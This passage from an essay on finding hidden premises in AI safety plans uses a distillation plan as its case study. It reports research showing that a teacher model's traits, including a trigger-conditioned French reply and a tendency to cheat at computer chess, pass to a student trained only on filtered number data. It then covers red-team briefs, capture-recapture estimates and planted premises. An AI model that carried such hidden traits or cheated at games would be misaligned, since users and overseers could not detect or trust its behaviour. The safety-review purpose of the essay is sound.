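| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the low percentages are far above chance. When both the starting weights and the order of the data differed, 5,010 runs beat every control. If the results were shuffled at random, 586 or fewer would do so 95% of the time. The median gain was tiny, but the largest was 61 points. Most of these models were small, and in one of the two model families the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. A developer who picks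 a teacher from another family therefore probably reduces the risk a great deal without removing it. Anyone who relied on the 2025 result alone could have replaced one false premise with another, that filtered data is safe when the teacher and student have different base models.

The 2025 experiments used simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The size of the effect depended heavily on the set-up, and every student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher.

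Vo and colleagues trained a chain of students, each on numbers generated by the one before. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the model's default instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. A team that tests only a student's answers could therefore miss the trait.

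The 2026 disputes are about how often subliminal learning happens and how strong it is in practice. Whatever their outcome, Gisler's dolphin result is enough to refute the premise that a trait passes *only* through related content.

### What specialists in distillation already knew

Someone outside the team may already have known that the premise was false, which would make this what risk analysts call an unknown known. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) reported an experiment ten years before the plan that might be an example of such knowledge.

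The researchers trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then used it to teach a smaller one. They removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. At first, the smaller network misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of these errors came from one number in the network, which made it answer "3" too rarely. After the researchers raised that number, the network misread only 14, so it got 98.6% right without training on a single 3. They chose the adjustment by looking at the test results, which makes that figure slightly too high.

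The student learned about threes because it trained on the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits. When a 2 looks slightly like a 3, the teacher gives it a slightly higher probability of being a 3, and the student learned what the missing digit looks like from thousands of such examples.

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher to give the same answer when an image's colours changed. Its student, which never saw the altered images, gave the same answer for 82.1% of image pairs, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. They also found that a student could inherit an unfair teacher's biases.

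So specialists knew that students pick up properties that nobody meant to teach. But these students saw the teacher's probabilities or internal features, whereas the student in the plan sees only finished text, which contains much less information. The hints in Hinton's experiment were also openly about threes. A team that knew both papers could reasonably have thought that filtered text was different. The general fact was an unknown known for a team that had never read this work. The specific fact, that filtered text can carry a trait, seems to have been new even to specialists. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that it was as if people who took a class in underwater basket weaving had caught their professor's addictions to alcohol and gambling.

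Cloud and colleagues connected their work to Hinton's. In their own version of his experiment, a student learned to recognise digits even though it saw no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for digits.

### Taking the plan through each step

In a self-check, the team would probably list four assumptions: the teacher writes good data, the filter catches nearly everything related to the trait, enough data survives the filter, and tests on the student would reveal the trait if some got through. These are sensible, and three of them concern the filter or what happens if it fails. Nobody would think to add that a perfect filter would be enough, because that assumption is why the team is building one.

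**Search from inside.** The evidence is that nobody can find the trait in the data, and the conclusion is that the student will not acquire it. When the team asks how the evidence could be true and the conclusion false, the obvious answer is that the filter missed something subtle. Many teams would stop there and improve the filter. If they went on to ask what had last tested the link between the evidence and the conclusion, someone might cite a case in which stricter filtering produced a better-behaved student. But that would happen whether related content was the only way the student could acquire the trait or just the main one.

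Comparing schools of thought looks more promising. People who clean training data tend to treat a trait as something that documents contain. Hinton and colleagues described a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, any output, even a list of numbers, is a sample of the whole mapping. Emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in February 2025, was a further reason to doubt that training data affects a model's behavior only on the topics the data covers.

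**Outsider.** A good candidate is a security researcher who studies model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by asking it questions and training on the answers. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) had found that nonsensical questions worked surprisingly well for this. Someone who knew that might ask, "If I can copy a model from its answers to gibberish, what does your filter stop?"

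A forensic linguist, who identifies authors by habits such as how often they write "upon", might ask whether anyone could tell from the filtered data which teacher had written it. If so, the data contains information about the teacher that the filter doesn't remove. Answering either question wouldn't prove that a trait will transfer, since an extraction researcher copies a model's skill at a task and not its unrelated habits. But the team would have had no evidence to answer either question.

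A red team's brief could read: "Suppose that the student gives malicious advice six months after release, and nobody can find a trace of malice in its training data. Explain how." The condition about the training data rules out the answer that the filter missed something. A smaller group would be asked to suppose the opposite, that the trait would never have reached the student and the filter needlessly discarded a third of the good data. Both groups need the filtered data, the discarded data, the teacher's instructions, and a record of which base model the teacher and student each came from. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask for that record in early 2025, which is a reason to give the groups more than they request.

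To test the premise, the team gives the teacher a harmless trait that is easy to measure, such as a favourite animal, and has it write data that cannot contain anything related to that trait. They train one student on this data and another on data from a neutral teacher. If the premise is true, both students will name the animal equally often. This is Cloud and colleagues' experiment, and a small team could have run it.

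Nief and colleagues found almost no effect for wolves at rank 4 and none for dolphins at any rank on the same model, so a team that ran only one of these experiments would have wrongly taken the premise as confirmed. A negative result is strong evidence only if the team has tried several traits and used the exact settings that it will use for the real student.

Before the test, the head of training data decides what the team will do if the student acquires the trait, and writes it down. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly. For this plan, that means removing the trait from the teacher before it generates any data. The team could also use a teacher from another family, or a detection method that researchers have since proposed, such as the one in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

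All of this is easy in hindsight, because anyone who has heard about the owls can choose the outsider who would have asked the right question. In early 2025 the extraction researcher would have been one candidate among dozens and might have spent the whole visit on how to keep attackers away from the teacher. The example shows that each step gave the team a chance to find the premise, but not how likely they were to find it.

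### Estimating how many premises a review missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching more. If half of the new catch has marks, they must have marked about half of the fish in the lake. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults their inspections have missed.

Suppose that one panel finds n₁ premises in a plan, another panel working separately finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. The later panel found a share m/n₁ of the earlier panel's premises. If it found the same share of all N premises, then n₂/N = m/n₁, and so

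N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

All the figures in the following table are invented.

| Comparison | Premises found | On both lists | Estimated total | Known so far | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider panel with another | 18 and 12 | 9 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Both insider panels with an outsider panel | 21 and 6 | 2 | 63 | 25 | 38 |

After the insider panels, the review appears to have missed only three premises. Three outsiders then find just six premises, but four of them are new, which raises the estimated total to 63.

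The estimate of 24 was too low because the formula assumes that every premise is equally easy to find. Suppose that insiders could notice 30 premises, of which 15 are easy and 15 hard. One panel finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the other finds 60% and 20%. On average they find 18 and 12, with 9 in common, as in the table. The formula gives 24 instead of 30 because both panels tend to find the same easy premises, which inflates the overlap.

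Premises that no insider can see make the underestimate larger, as they did in the formula for correlated misses. If there are 33 of them, the true total is 63, but the two insider panels will produce the same lists and the same estimate of 24 as they would if there were none.

Engineers have better formulas for cases where some faults are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists the jackknife among the most effective in software engineering. For two panels, it adds half the premises that only one panel found to the number of known premises, which gives 21 + 12/2 = 27. That is closer to 30, but it can't count the invisible premises either. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, so it helps to keep a separate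 list for each reviewer, not only for each panel.

The estimate of 63 has a different problem, because it depends on an overlap of only two premises. If three of the outsiders' six premises had already been known, instead of two, the estimate would have been 42, and if only one had, it would have been 126. A rough 95% interval runs from 27 to nearly 500. The estimate may also be too high, because outsiders notice different things from insiders and will overlap with them less than they would by chance. If two of the outsiders' four new premises turn out to be misunderstandings, the estimate falls to 42.

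It is therefore safer for an organiser to report that the review has found at least 25 premises, and that most of what outsiders find is still new, than to report that 38 are missing. Because outsiders are still finding mostly new premises, there is good reason to bring in another panel of them from other fields. If most of the premises that panel finds are already on the list, the organiser has some grounds for stopping.

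The estimate also depends on deciding when two differently worded entries state the same premise. One person who sat on none of the panels should match the lists without knowing which panel wrote each entry. Merging entries too freely inflates the overlap and makes the review look more complete than it is.

### Planting premises

Capture-recapture compares reviewers only with each other. The organiser can also test them against a known answer by planting premises in their copy of the plan and counting how many they find. Software testers do the same with faults in a program.

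For the distillation plan, the organiser could add a sentence saying that the team will test the student in English, although a fifth of its users write in other languages. Another sentence could say that the teacher will write data for three months, which assumes that its supplier won't update it in that time. Suppose that the organiser plants ten such premises and the two insider panels together find eight. If they find real premises at the same rate, the 21 real premises they found are about 80% of a total of about 26. With only ten planted, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47.

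This check has the same weakness as capture-recapture among insiders, because an organiser can plant only premises she can think of, and those are easier to find. She can improve it by planting premises that fooled the field until recently. The premise behind the distillation plan would have been ideal in July 2025, but many alignment researchers have since heard of subliminal learning and would spot the premise immediately. She can still use it to test outsiders who haven't heard of subliminal learning.

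A low score on this check is more informative than a high one. If a panel finds only two of the ten, its failure to flag anything in the rest of the plan is very weak evidence that the rest is sound. A panel that finds eight may still miss every premise that its field takes for granted.

The organiser should tell reviewers in advance that the plan contains planted premises, or they may feel tricked when they find out. Someone else should keep the list of planted premises and check that all of them have been removed before anyone uses the plan to make a decision.

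### A rough budget

The figures below are guesses for a plan of this size. They cover people's time but not computing.

| Work | People | Days each | Reviewer days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own list and written inferences | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Two insider panels of three | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| One outsider panel, including four days each to learn the subject | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Planting premises, keeping the log and matching the lists | 1 | 5 | 5 |
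| Red team | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Smaller group with the opposite brief | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Test with a harmless trait | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | | 99 |

In the invented example, the later insider panel added three premises in six days, or two days for each. The outsiders added four in 18 days, or four and a half days for each. A third insider panel as good as the later one would add about two more, at three days each, so insiders still look faster per premise. But they would be finding hard-to-spot premises that another alignment team might also catch. The outsiders' four include some that no alignment team would catch, and an error in one of those could affect every laboratory at once.

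A group with only 30 days could spend four on its own list, six on one insider panel and 12 on two outsiders, leaving eight for a smaller test. It would give up the red team, the planted premises and any useful estimate of what it had missed. Any group, however much time it has, should set aside the days for the test before the review begins, because working through a long list of objections can easily use up the time needed to find out whether one of them is right.
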